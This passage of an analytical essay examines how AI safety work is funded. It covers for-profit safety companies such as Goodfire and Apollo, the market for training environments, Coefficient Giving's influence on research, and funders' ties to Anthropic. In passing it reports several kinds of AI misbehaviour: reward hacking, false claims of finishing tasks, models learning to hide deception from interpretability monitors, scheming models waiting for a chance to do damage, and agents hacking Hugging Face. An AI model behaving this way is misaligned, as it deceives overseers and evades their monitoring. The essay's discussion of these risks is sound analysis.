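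A second reason is capital, which a nonprofit cannot raise by selling shares, a drawback Hansmann also recognised. Mawby and Landes put venture capital investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, hundreds of times Manifund's total for AI safety philanthropy that year. Venture capital can also arrive faster. Luthien, a small safety nonprofit that decided to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, complained that grants move more slowly than the market it hoped to influence. Luthien was also joining an incubator that only takes for-profit companies, so an investor's rules helped to decide its legal form, much as a grantmaker's might have.

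Their third reason is that a company can put safety measures in places that research papers don't affect. A request to an AI product at work may pass through filters, software that chooses between models, and monitoring tools before and after the model answers. Mawby and Landes compared this to a card payment, where several firms can stop a fraud before the bank releases the money. A safety company could sell a safety check for any of these stages of an AI request without waiting for a frontier lab to adopt its ideas.

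Customer feedback helps only if customers pay for work that makes AI safer. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) that a safety company is a good idea only where improving the product for customers also reduces extreme risks, and "an actively bad idea" where it doesn't. He thought monitoring AI agents was the most promising area and advised against companies for theoretical research and most governance work, which have no clear product.

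Hobbhahn also described how a company could go wrong by "getting pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, find that the labs pay more for tests of general ability and for training environments, and gradually move its staff to those. At each step, the founders could tell themselves that the extra income would support safety work later. He said this might sometimes be true, but it is really hard to tell when, and he worried about his own motivated reasoning.

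Suppose, in the worked example, that labs are the only customers. Labs know quite well what is useful to them, so let a project's sales depend on L plus a small amount of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-selling tenth of projects then has an average L of 1.68. If V and L are independent, the average V of these projects is 0, compared with the 0.59 that funders achieved despite their imprecise judgement. If V and L have a correlation of 0.5, the average V is 0.84, still below the funders' 1.06 at the same correlation. Selecting projects by their sales to labs gives a higher average V than the funders' choices only if the correlation is above about 0.76. Faster feedback does not help, because more frequent sales figures measure L more precisely but add no new information about V.

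Customers outside the labs could give better feedback, but only on failures they notice. A founder of Andon Labs, a Y Combinator startup, predicted that people will pay to have AI problems solved once those problems start to hurt them. Customer feedback works when an agent deletes a company's database, and Hobbhahn suggested that such incidents are early versions of more dangerous behaviour, so the lessons may carry over. It works much less well for a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to do serious damage, because a client that has never caught a model scheming can't tell whether a monitor would detect it.

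Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* offers cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible, as an encouraging parallel. Cybersecurity customers have a clear interest in avoiding break-ins, and they suffer them often enough to learn which products fail. But nobody could improve a defence against a one-off catastrophe this way.

### The dispute over training environments

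Habryka predicted that young founders would end up selling training environments to the labs, which gives this argument a concrete test. In a typical environment, a model gets an instruction and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons on a copy of a website. A program then grades the attempt, and the lab adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from frontier labs, smaller AI developers and the startups that make environments, for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

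In the market they described, contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. They cited a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which is nearly twice Manifund's estimate of all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025. One contract worth $1 million a quarter would bring a founder as much in a year as about seven average SFF grants.

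Most of the demand has little to do with safety. Interviewees expected growth mainly in coding and in office work such as filing expenses or updating customer records. One founder said labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This fits Habryka's worry, as does a critic's hypothetical example in the thread of a company selling an environment for navigating Wikipedia as a way to reduce false statements. The critic considered this "a straightforward capabilities push" with a safety label.

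Commercial and safety interests overlap in one important area, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a later version of the code. Buyers cared about resistance to this more than any other quality. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law in a model's training. Labs want to prevent it because a hacked task wastes expensive computing time, and people worried about deception dislike training that rewards cheating. Here V and L probably rise together, at least for the kinds of cheating that the buyer can detect.

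The commenter who defended safety-related environments thought they would help monitors spot malign behaviour. Current models write insecure code or wrongly report finishing a task so often that a monitor which raised an alarm every time would be useless. If training made such behaviour rare, developers could set their monitors to react to smaller signs. The commenter also thought, but was unsure, that some of the training might reduce real misalignment, at least until models become wildly superhuman.

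In making this defence, the commenter conceded that the work is a worse choice than most technical safety research for people who understand the field well. The commenter's main worry was that it could make labs look more competent than they are and prevent small accidents that would have served as warnings. The commenter accepted that risk because they believed well-executed ordinary methods have a better than even chance of producing AI systems that are more capable than people and trustworthy enough to continue the safety research. Someone who puts that chance at 5% could accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that the environments do more harm than good.

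The seller's effect also depends on what the labs would have done anyway. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were building substantially more environments themselves. If a lab would have made a similar environment a few months later, the seller has added little safety or danger, and the main loss is that a capable founder didn't work on something else.

Kidd said in November 2025 that he knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with roughly 150 organisations promoting safety. Habryka replied that the business had only just become highly profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. The sums Barber and Denain reported make his bet look reasonable, but they do not show how many of the new sellers came from the safety community.

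### How Goodfire and Apollo earn their money

Goodfire, founded in 2024, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SFF's recommendations for all of 2025 came to less than a quarter of the amount Goodfire raised. The company sells a platform for examining, training and monitoring models. It named Microsoft as a partner, along with three health and biology organisations: the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente. SiliconANGLE (2026) identified Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers. By studying Prima Mente's model, Goodfire found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease.

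None of Goodfire's named customers is a frontier lab, so the objection that safety companies mostly serve the labs does not describe it well, although Anthropic did invest in its 2025 funding round. But a hospital that pays to understand a biological model is not trying to find out whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers. Goodfire is betting that the same tools will serve both purposes.

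That bet is plausible for basic methods and less certain for particular uses of them. Goodfire reported that it had halved a language model's false statements by using interpretability during training, a result customers want. But some safety researchers worry that training a model against a signal from its internals could teach it to hide whatever the signal detects, which would make interpretability less useful for catching deception. Customers who see fewer false statements would not notice that deception had become harder to catch.

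Apollo gets money from customers, investors and donors. It evaluates models for frontier labs, and Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand for this work as one reason for becoming a public benefit corporation in January. It raised money from investors to build products, while donors still pay for its governance work and part of its research. One of the investors was Macroscopic, which Manifund's table also lists as a grantmaker, so a funder can be both a donor and an investor.

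Apollo's main product is Watcher, which checks what AI coding agents are about to do, blocks risky actions and keeps a record for the client's security team. In January, Hobbhahn wrote that broad demand for such monitoring was still unproven. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a later recruitment post, reported that many organisations were using Watcher. This answers Hobbhahn's question about demand, but leaves open whether catching today's careless agents teaches Apollo how to catch a more capable one that is trying to avoid detection.

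Apollo has tried to use its board to limit the pressure away from its mission. It reserved the third seat, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the third seat. One director out of three can object to a decision but can't win a vote alone, so the director's influence depends largely on what the company's rules allow them to block.

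### What customers and investors miss

Young companies often live on investment for years before they have much revenue, and until then they too depend on the judgement of people who do not use the product. Goodfire's February announcement included its valuation but no sales figures. Investors follow fashions, as grantmakers do, and a participant in the Kidd thread warned that looking for safety ideas that venture capitalists will fund is a recipe for "nice-sounding but ultimately useless ideas". Mawby and Landes conceded that companies spend money on sales teams and on metrics meant to attract investors, money that could have gone towards making the product safer.

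Actual sales can also mislead. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many vendors use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, leaving plenty of useless environments around, even though the buyers are among the most technically expert customers anywhere. Sellers may also learn little about how customers use their environments. One founder said it would be hard to know how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example solutions. Someone who sold a safety-related environment might never find out whether it had made a model safer.

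The deeper problem is that customers have little financial reason to prevent harm to people outside the sale. Suppose a monitoring tool would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, making it worth $10 billion a year to the world. A client company worth $1 billion cannot lose more than its own value, so the reduced risk is worth at most $1 million a year to it. It has even less reason to pay if it expects other companies to buy the tool. The client will therefore judge the product almost entirely on ordinary matters such as price, speed and everyday mistakes.

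Another participant in the thread pointed out that investors can sensibly back many risky startups because the most they can lose is what they put in, while a safety company that speeds up dangerous AI could do unlimited damage to everyone else. Kidd thought this risk was small for most startups, because so many people already work on making AI more capable that one more company changes little.

Critics who call for-profit safety companies harmful are usually thinking of the largest ones. In *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, a commenter first claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier models. The commenter decided that narrow companies with useful services and almost no chance of speeding up general AI were probably beneficial. By that standard, a company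 like Apollo could be beneficial, provided it can resist moving into more profitable work for the labs.

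## How can one large funder steer research without giving orders?

A funder may influence its grantees without asking them for anything. Critics of Coefficient Giving, many of whom wrote when it was still called Open Philanthropy, argue that its ordinary decisions about whom to fund, what to avoid and how much to explain have changed what researchers work on. They rarely accuse it of dictating results.

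### Selection through growth and training

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows how a funder can mislead a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Its example is a group of heart drugs from the 1970s and 1980s. Many doctors expected these drugs to save lives by suppressing the irregular heartbeat that came before most heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group measured whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks instead of years.

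Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. The money didn't change Morganroth's views, but it helped him publish a great deal, and he went on to chair a conference on how regulators should judge such drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quicker test became standard even among researchers with no industry money. A large randomised trial eventually found that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

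Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen even if every researcher was honest. Twenty researchers choose between a drug that works 45% of the time and a better treatment that works 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment they think is better, shares the results with colleagues, and updates by Bayes' rule. Researchers count success in slightly different ways, so the drug looks better to some than to others. A company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by showing a success rate above 48%.

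Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone already there. The chance of copying a particular researcher k is

E(k) / (sum of everyone's E),

where E is the number of trials a researcher runs per round. Suppose that ten of the twenty use methods that favour the drug and everyone runs 75 trials. A newcomer then has a 50% chance of learning such a method. If the company pays for 20 extra trials for each of those ten, the chance rises to 950/1,700, or about 56%. With 100 extra trials it is 70%. The newcomers train others in turn, so the advantage compounds. In the simulations, more company money made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. When everyone used the same method to begin with, the company had nothing to select and its money had no such effect.

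Adding an independent funder that rewarded productivity made things worse. This funder supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. Researchers start with 50 to 100 trials, so about half pass that threshold without company money. Company money adds 20 trials, so about 90% of the researchers who receive it pass, since they only need to start above 55. The independent funder therefore mostly reinforces the company's choices. It helped considerably when it didn't count company-funded trials toward the threshold.

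A grant to FAR.AI shows how a funder's preferences could reach the next generation of AI safety researchers. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records that in September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years, partly to enlarge the group's technical team and partly to start an internship and fellowship programme. The interns will learn how FAR.AI works, and some will probably later supervise interns themselves. In 2024, Habryka reported second-hand that FAR.AI was unhappy with pressure from the funder to do more of this training and less of the intellectual work it considered important.

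The comparison with drug companies is weaker on motive. The companies liked the quick test because it helped them sell drugs, whereas Coefficient has no comparable product. If its staff choose better methods than average, growth and training will spread those methods. A simulation of 20 people also can't show how strong the effect is in a real field.

The result about the second funder probably matters more for AI safety. A new donor who looks for groups with long publication lists and experienced staff will often find groups that Coefficient has already paid to publish and hire. The donor could therefore reinforce Coefficient's choices even if the two are entirely independent.

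### What applicants leave out

A funder can influence which projects researchers propose before it reads any applications, because applicants guess what it will support. Suppose a researcher values an unusual project at 10 and a conventional one at 6, in invented units, and guesses that a funder would pay for the unusual one 20% of the time and the conventional one 50% of the time. The expected values are 2 and 3, so the researcher proposes the conventional project. If the funder would really have paid for the unusual one 40% of the time, its expected value was 4, and the researcher should have proposed it. Neither the researcher nor the funder discovers the mistake, because the funder never sees the unusual proposal.

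Habryka argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had left its grantees no choice but to guess what Moskovitz did not want to fund. He thought its staff could not easily tell them, because the explanation would itself cause trouble for Moskovitz, and that grantees who did not work it out would gradually lose their funding. He described his comment as speculation about behaviour that people have reasons to hide, though he was confident of the broad trend.

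In response to this kind of criticism, Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog, said that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused a grant were wrong. It declined most of what it saw, often because staff were busy or another funder was a better fit. This is reassuring about the funder's motives, but also suggests applicants were working from bad information.

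The two men disagreed most sharply about conservative groups working on AI policy. Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures had ruled out funding only some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. He said they had searched for years and were short of good proposals rather than money. Habryka thought the team did not know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of its own earlier choices. A funder would see a shortage of proposals if few capable conservatives cared about AI risk, but also if many did and had heard that applying was a waste of time.

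More recently, Coefficient's post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reported that Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. The gaps include policy work in neglected countries and software to keep frontier models secure. This suggests that Coefficient doesn't want only a narrow range of work, but it leaves the same uncertainty about whether suitable founders are missing or just haven't applied.

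A funder can publish what it wants so that researchers don't have to guess. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, listed research areas with guidance on each and asked for only 300 words at first. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and invite strong applicants to write a full proposal. This takes a researcher much less work than writing a full proposal without knowing whether the funder is interested. The list also gives researchers a reason to choose from its areas, so a funder may see less work on a good idea it forgot to include.

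### Controversy and the 2024 exits

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and by default stop expanding into new ones. The exits amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, chose them. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and stressed that the decision did not reflect on the value of the work.

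The announcement did not list the areas. People who followed the grants named wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (AI systems that might have morally significant experiences). Habryka also named several projects connected with the rationalist community around LessWrong.

Moskovitz discussed the decision at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected to the phrase "PR risk" as too narrow, because controversial grants also caused him stress and used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He worried, for example, that research on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, which is only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He hoped other donors would pay for the work and help defend it.

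The change affected more than the grants that ended. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work over the previous 18 months. A member of the group wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding* that another foundation had promised to sustain its insect work through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals lacked secure funding. The member also estimated, speculatively, that the change had cost the group significant funding for research on digital sentience.

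Habryka's more serious complaint was that a group working in an excluded area might lose support for its other work too, unless the excluded part was very small. He wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had told him this. If so, the 5% figure understates the effect, because a group with one controversial project and nine acceptable ones has good reason to drop the controversial one. Moskovitz said he had first tried to be more selective, but had found that his impressions when making a grant were a poor guide to what followed. He agreed with Habryka that his decisions had a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy, said he had not intended it, and offered to try to reduce it.

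These exits clearly show that one donor's dislike of controversy can close areas of research. They are much weaker evidence of capture by the labs, because the labs gain nothing when research on shrimp stops. Digital minds could be an exception, since evidence that a model can suffer would be awkward for the company selling it, but Moskovitz said he was worried about how the public sees AI safety.

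Good Ventures later relaxed the policy, and by October 2025 it was willing to consider work on digital minds again, as well as a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future. By then, researchers had gone more than a year without knowing whether the policy would change, and someone who took a different job in the meantime may not return.

### When evaluators refuse the money

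When a group turns down a dominant funder's money, other groups can become more dependent on that funder. Habryka argued that this had happened with METR and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group founded by Paul Christiano. He wrote, without giving figures, that both had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, and so had taken a very large fraction of what other funders had to give. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and might do so again.

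In a simple example, ten groups each need $10 million. A large funder has $80 million and smaller funders have $20 million, so on average each group gets 80% of its money from the large funder. Now two evaluators refuse that money for good reasons and raise all $20 million from the smaller funders. They are independent of the large funder, which still provides 80% of the field's money, but the other eight groups now depend on it for everything.

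The real effect is probably smaller. According to Manifund's November figures, funders other than Coefficient gave $157 million in 2025. If evaluators that refused Coefficient's money had received an assumed $40 million of that, the remaining groups would have depended on Coefficient for 78% of their money instead of 72%. In 2026, the same $40 million would raise that share only from 54% to 55%, because other funders expect to give much more.

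Groups that accept Coefficient's money can add to the same shortage by limiting its share of their income. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. If every grantee had set the limit at half in 2025, and other donors' giving had stayed the same, Coefficient could have placed only $157 million of its $409 million. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser gave such limits as one reason groups that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of money.

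### A small team and no scoresheet

When Habryka made his criticisms, Open Philanthropy's website listed only two people making technical AI safety grants. Peter Favaloro, one of its technical grantmakers, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back this work over the previous year or two. Some research topics may therefore have been neglected because no grantmaker had time to read about them. But Favaloro also said the team was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund when it looked for opportunities it was missing.

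Coefficient Giving's AI safety team has grown a great deal, but fewer people now approve each grant. An earlier edition of Manifund's bulletin counted 70 Coefficient staff working on AI safety and 226 grants in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient reported that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first discussing the idea of an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, it had approved $10 million for the project. Requiring fewer approvals can make a funder more willing to back unusual proposals, because fewer people have to be convinced, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to notice an investigator's bias.

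Adding grantmakers helps less if they share the same background. Muehlhauser named four grantmakers his team had hired straight from university or soon after, all of whom had directed a lot of money in their first 18 months. Another commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and SFF. None of the grantmakers seemed to have made grants for a foundation outside effective altruism. The group's head had a grievance, having never learned what donors expected the group to achieve, but also had relevant experience from five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services.

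Those competitions used written scoring criteria. A housing programme might get up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, and everyone could see the final totals. The author found no similar system for most AI governance grants. He sent the five funders a draft to correct, and some offered corrections, but none changed the main point.

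Under the proposal, a grantmaker could override the scores with a written explanation. The main benefit would be to let outsiders see and criticise a funder's priorities. They could object to specific weights, such as 20 points for support from lab staff and five for independence from the labs. But apartments are much easier to score than research whose value may be unclear for years, and applicants would shape their proposals to the scoresheet just as they now shape them to rumours.

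Coefficient is moving towards more active grantmaking, in which staff find a gap, design a project and recruit a founder. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that his team had closed one open call for proposals to make time for this. The shift gives a few grantmakers more influence over which projects exist. However, their wish list included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors, which the labs might not welcome.

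### Have the field's founders lost their funding?

Habryka's best-known charge was that he couldn't think of anyone who had created or shaped AI safety and could still get money from Open Philanthropy. His list included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He later clarified that he meant money for the work these people thought most important. Many could have been paid to do something else, but he thought that made matters worse, because the field would lose their judgement about what to do.

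Other commenters quickly found exceptions. Habryka conceded that Christiano was a special case and that Carl Shulman, another early researcher, could probably get funding. His list also included Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy until the following year. Another commenter objected that several early researchers didn't need grants because they worked for labs or governments. That did little to reassure Habryka, who considered the incentives in labs even worse.

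The list was thus a set of predictions rather than a record of refusals. By 2022, Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on it, directly or indirectly. It had also been the largest funder of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka considered this irrelevant to his claim because the funder had since changed. He also had a personal stake, as Open Philanthropy had stopped funding his organisation, Lightcone.

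His guess about Redwood is the easiest to check. He thought, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood could not get money from Open Philanthropy if it tried. Open Philanthropy had earlier given it $5.3 million for general support. A Good Ventures grant page recorded another $1.1 million in 2025 for Redwood's work with outside researchers, and Coefficient Giving gave it about $36.6 million in November 2025. By September 2026, Coefficient had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years.

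Habryka's prediction did not hold for long, but he may have been right about 2024, when Redwood reported almost no revenue. Perhaps the funder, Coefficient Giving, changed its view of technical research. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its belief that more capable models made such research more valuable, and said it was trying to catch up. This explanation is less sinister than a blacklist, but it shows how much one funder's change of mind can affect a group.

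Geoffrey Irving, one of the early researchers who the objector said no longer needed a grant, now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. The examples of Irving and Redwood are strong evidence that Coefficient hasn't abandoned the field's early technical researchers in general. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would pay Yudkowsky to campaign against building superintelligence.

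### Evaluations and voluntary promises

Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy had directed too much talent into testing models and writing responsible scaling policies. In these policies, a lab promises to take extra precautions if tests show that a model has certain dangerous abilities. The lab writes its own policy and can usually change it. The commenter believed that a bias towards trusting the labs explained much of the funder's enthusiasm, and expected people to look back on it as a mistake.

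The same commenter reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to tell policymakers plainly that AI could escape human control. This person described a culture around the funder in which people were expected to check with others before acting and were criticised more readily for acting than for not acting. The commenter doubted that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which many leading researchers signed, could have come from inside that culture.

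Open Philanthropy reportedly thought that some of the would-be messengers were too inexperienced and that the possible harm was too great. These are serious concerns in policy work, where a careless meeting with a legislator can damage the reputation of everyone who comes later. At the time, few people understood both advanced AI and government. The commenter accepted that the funder's caution might sometimes have prevented harm, and thought the funder had become less obstructive. The commenter also credited it with building much of the field, including the careers of some leading policy people in Britain.

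Others besides the labs use evaluations. Coefficient Giving had supported Cybench, which tests hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which helps measure biological risks. It reported that national AI safety institutes had adopted such tests. A government that wants to regulate dangerous models needs to know which ones are dangerous. To prove the charge, a critic would need to show that Open Philanthropy's money or advice led people to choose evaluations over more useful work. The commenter relied mainly on a recollection of how influential its leaders had been.

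Muehlhauser rejected the suggestion that his team trusted the labs. He wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that groups he had helped to fund were regularly proposing rules that nearly all those companies opposed. He also posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised the companies. Habryka noticed that the list included journalists from an outlet that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected the list. The remaining names show that grantees can criticise labs in public, but not how many hold back criticism.

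### Coefficient's own case for more funders

In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving conceded much of what critics had argued about the concentration of funding. It wrote that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's philanthropy and that other donors could "correct our blind spots". It said that some promising work, such as that of conservative policy groups, might not suit Good Ventures. It also noted that a policy group's donors affect its credibility, so a European group, for example, benefits from European money.

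According to the post, Coefficient could typically offer outside donors opportunities that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Some of the difference comes from grantees needing a second funder, and some from good projects that Good Ventures won't support. The estimate was part of an appeal for donors, so Coefficient had an incentive to make it high.

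Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was partly to blame for the shortage of alternative funders. He had worked on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to help new donors give money away. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and discouraged him from doing it. Another commenter doubted that its money would have helped, since a rival that depends on Open Philanthropy isn't very independent. Moskovitz regretted the lost time, accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it, and said the FTX fund had made him feel for a while that other large donors were arriving.

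Coefficient's grants since that post cover a fairly wide range of technical work, including Resolution's alignment research, Redwood's control research and the mathematics institute. Coefficient also gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and its effects on the economy. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days, so at least one heavily funded group has looked into a lab's failures. An equally damaging investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of such a group's independence, because Coefficient has closer personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

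### Groups that want a pause

The largest apparent gap in Coefficient's funding is in campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The article disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so Coefficient's money did not stop Transformer from printing the accusation.

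Other donors support the campaign on a small scale. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000 for public awareness and community work, about a 350th of what Coefficient recommended for Redwood. None of the grants Coefficient described in its October 2025 and September 2026 posts went to a group campaigning mainly for a pause. Those posts give only selected examples, but together with Elmore's complaint they suggest that Coefficient has given little or nothing to public campaigns for a pause.

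A wish to protect Anthropic could explain this, as could Moskovitz's dislike of controversy or an honest judgement that protests do little good. Dislike of controversy fits more of the known facts, because Good Ventures also withdrew from controversial work on animals, where Anthropic had nothing to gain. Habryka thought that telling Anthropic to stop was riskier for a grantee than mixing praise with criticism, but he did not think the funder's concern for reputation did the most harm in this area.

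Muehlhauser's public position makes it less likely that the motive was simply to silence the campaign. He has written that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue this loudly and repeatedly, and that a lack of political will is the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he credited most concrete progress so far to years of quieter work by dozens of people. His list of projects that Coefficient wanted to start in 2026 included technology for verifying agreements about AI, which governments would need in order to check that others were obeying any negotiated pause.

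Elmore argues that judgements about whether protests work can create their own evidence. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea of a pause. A funder can make the same mistake if it refuses to pay for organisers and then treats a small movement as proof that organising doesn't work. Coefficient would get better evidence by paying for a few campaigns and comparing the results with those in similar places that had none. Ten campaigns at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, about 0.2% of what it expects to spend on AI this year.

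## How close are the main funders to the labs?

Elmore accuses Coefficient of serving Anthropic in particular, and the people behind the field's largest funders do have personal and financial ties to that company. The ties began when Anthropic's future founders still worked at OpenAI.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who would help oversee safety and governance and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for.

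Open Philanthropy reasoned that the organisations building the most advanced AI would probably be essential to making it safe. Safety researchers would need to work alongside the people building the systems, and AI safety would gain legitimacy if a leading lab took it seriously. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks, so it wanted to get close to OpenAI early. It was clearly right about OpenAI's importance.

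Open Philanthropy disclosed on the same page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not name the advisers it had relied on, but at least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. It also expected the existing relationships between its staff and OpenAI's to make communication easier, and counted them as an advantage, though many grantmakers would treat them as a problem.

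The grant was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI that October (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that it exceeded all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else in return for the seat, and that the obvious candidate was public support from a funder known for worrying about AI risk. He called this "mutual validation".

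A comment in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* described the offer of the seat as less calculated, saying that young organisations often give board seats to major backers and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had apparently treated the offer as a friendly invitation. Another comment noted that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Whatever Altman's motives, OpenAI could have gained credibility from the grant, and a friendly invitation is not evidence that the seat made OpenAI safer.

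Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then the Amodeis and several colleagues had left the company to found Anthropic, so the funder's closest contacts worked for a competitor of the lab it had paid to influence.

### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is now Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was working on the company's responsible scaling policy and other safety planning for highly advanced AI.

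Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, before he joined the lab, and Berger had run Open Philanthropy since 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* credited him with doing "far more than any other individual" to establish its culture, values and institutional views. He can no longer approve its grants, but he largely shaped the organisation's approach to AI.

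Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025. At Open Philanthropy, he had led the team that examined the funder's main assumptions about AI by researching how soon advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had already hired the person who did most to form Open Philanthropy's outlook.

### Shares in Anthropic

Two of the field's major donors also invested in Anthropic. Dario Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn then led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million (International Business Times, *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'*, 2026). Dustin Moskovitz also invested early and has since moved part of his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. He is the main donor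 behind Coefficient, and both men give through SFF.

*Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) put Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion. This is a press estimate rather than a figure from a company filing, and it could be well off. If it is roughly right, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the stake's value by about $180 million, nearly three times what SFF expects to give away this year.

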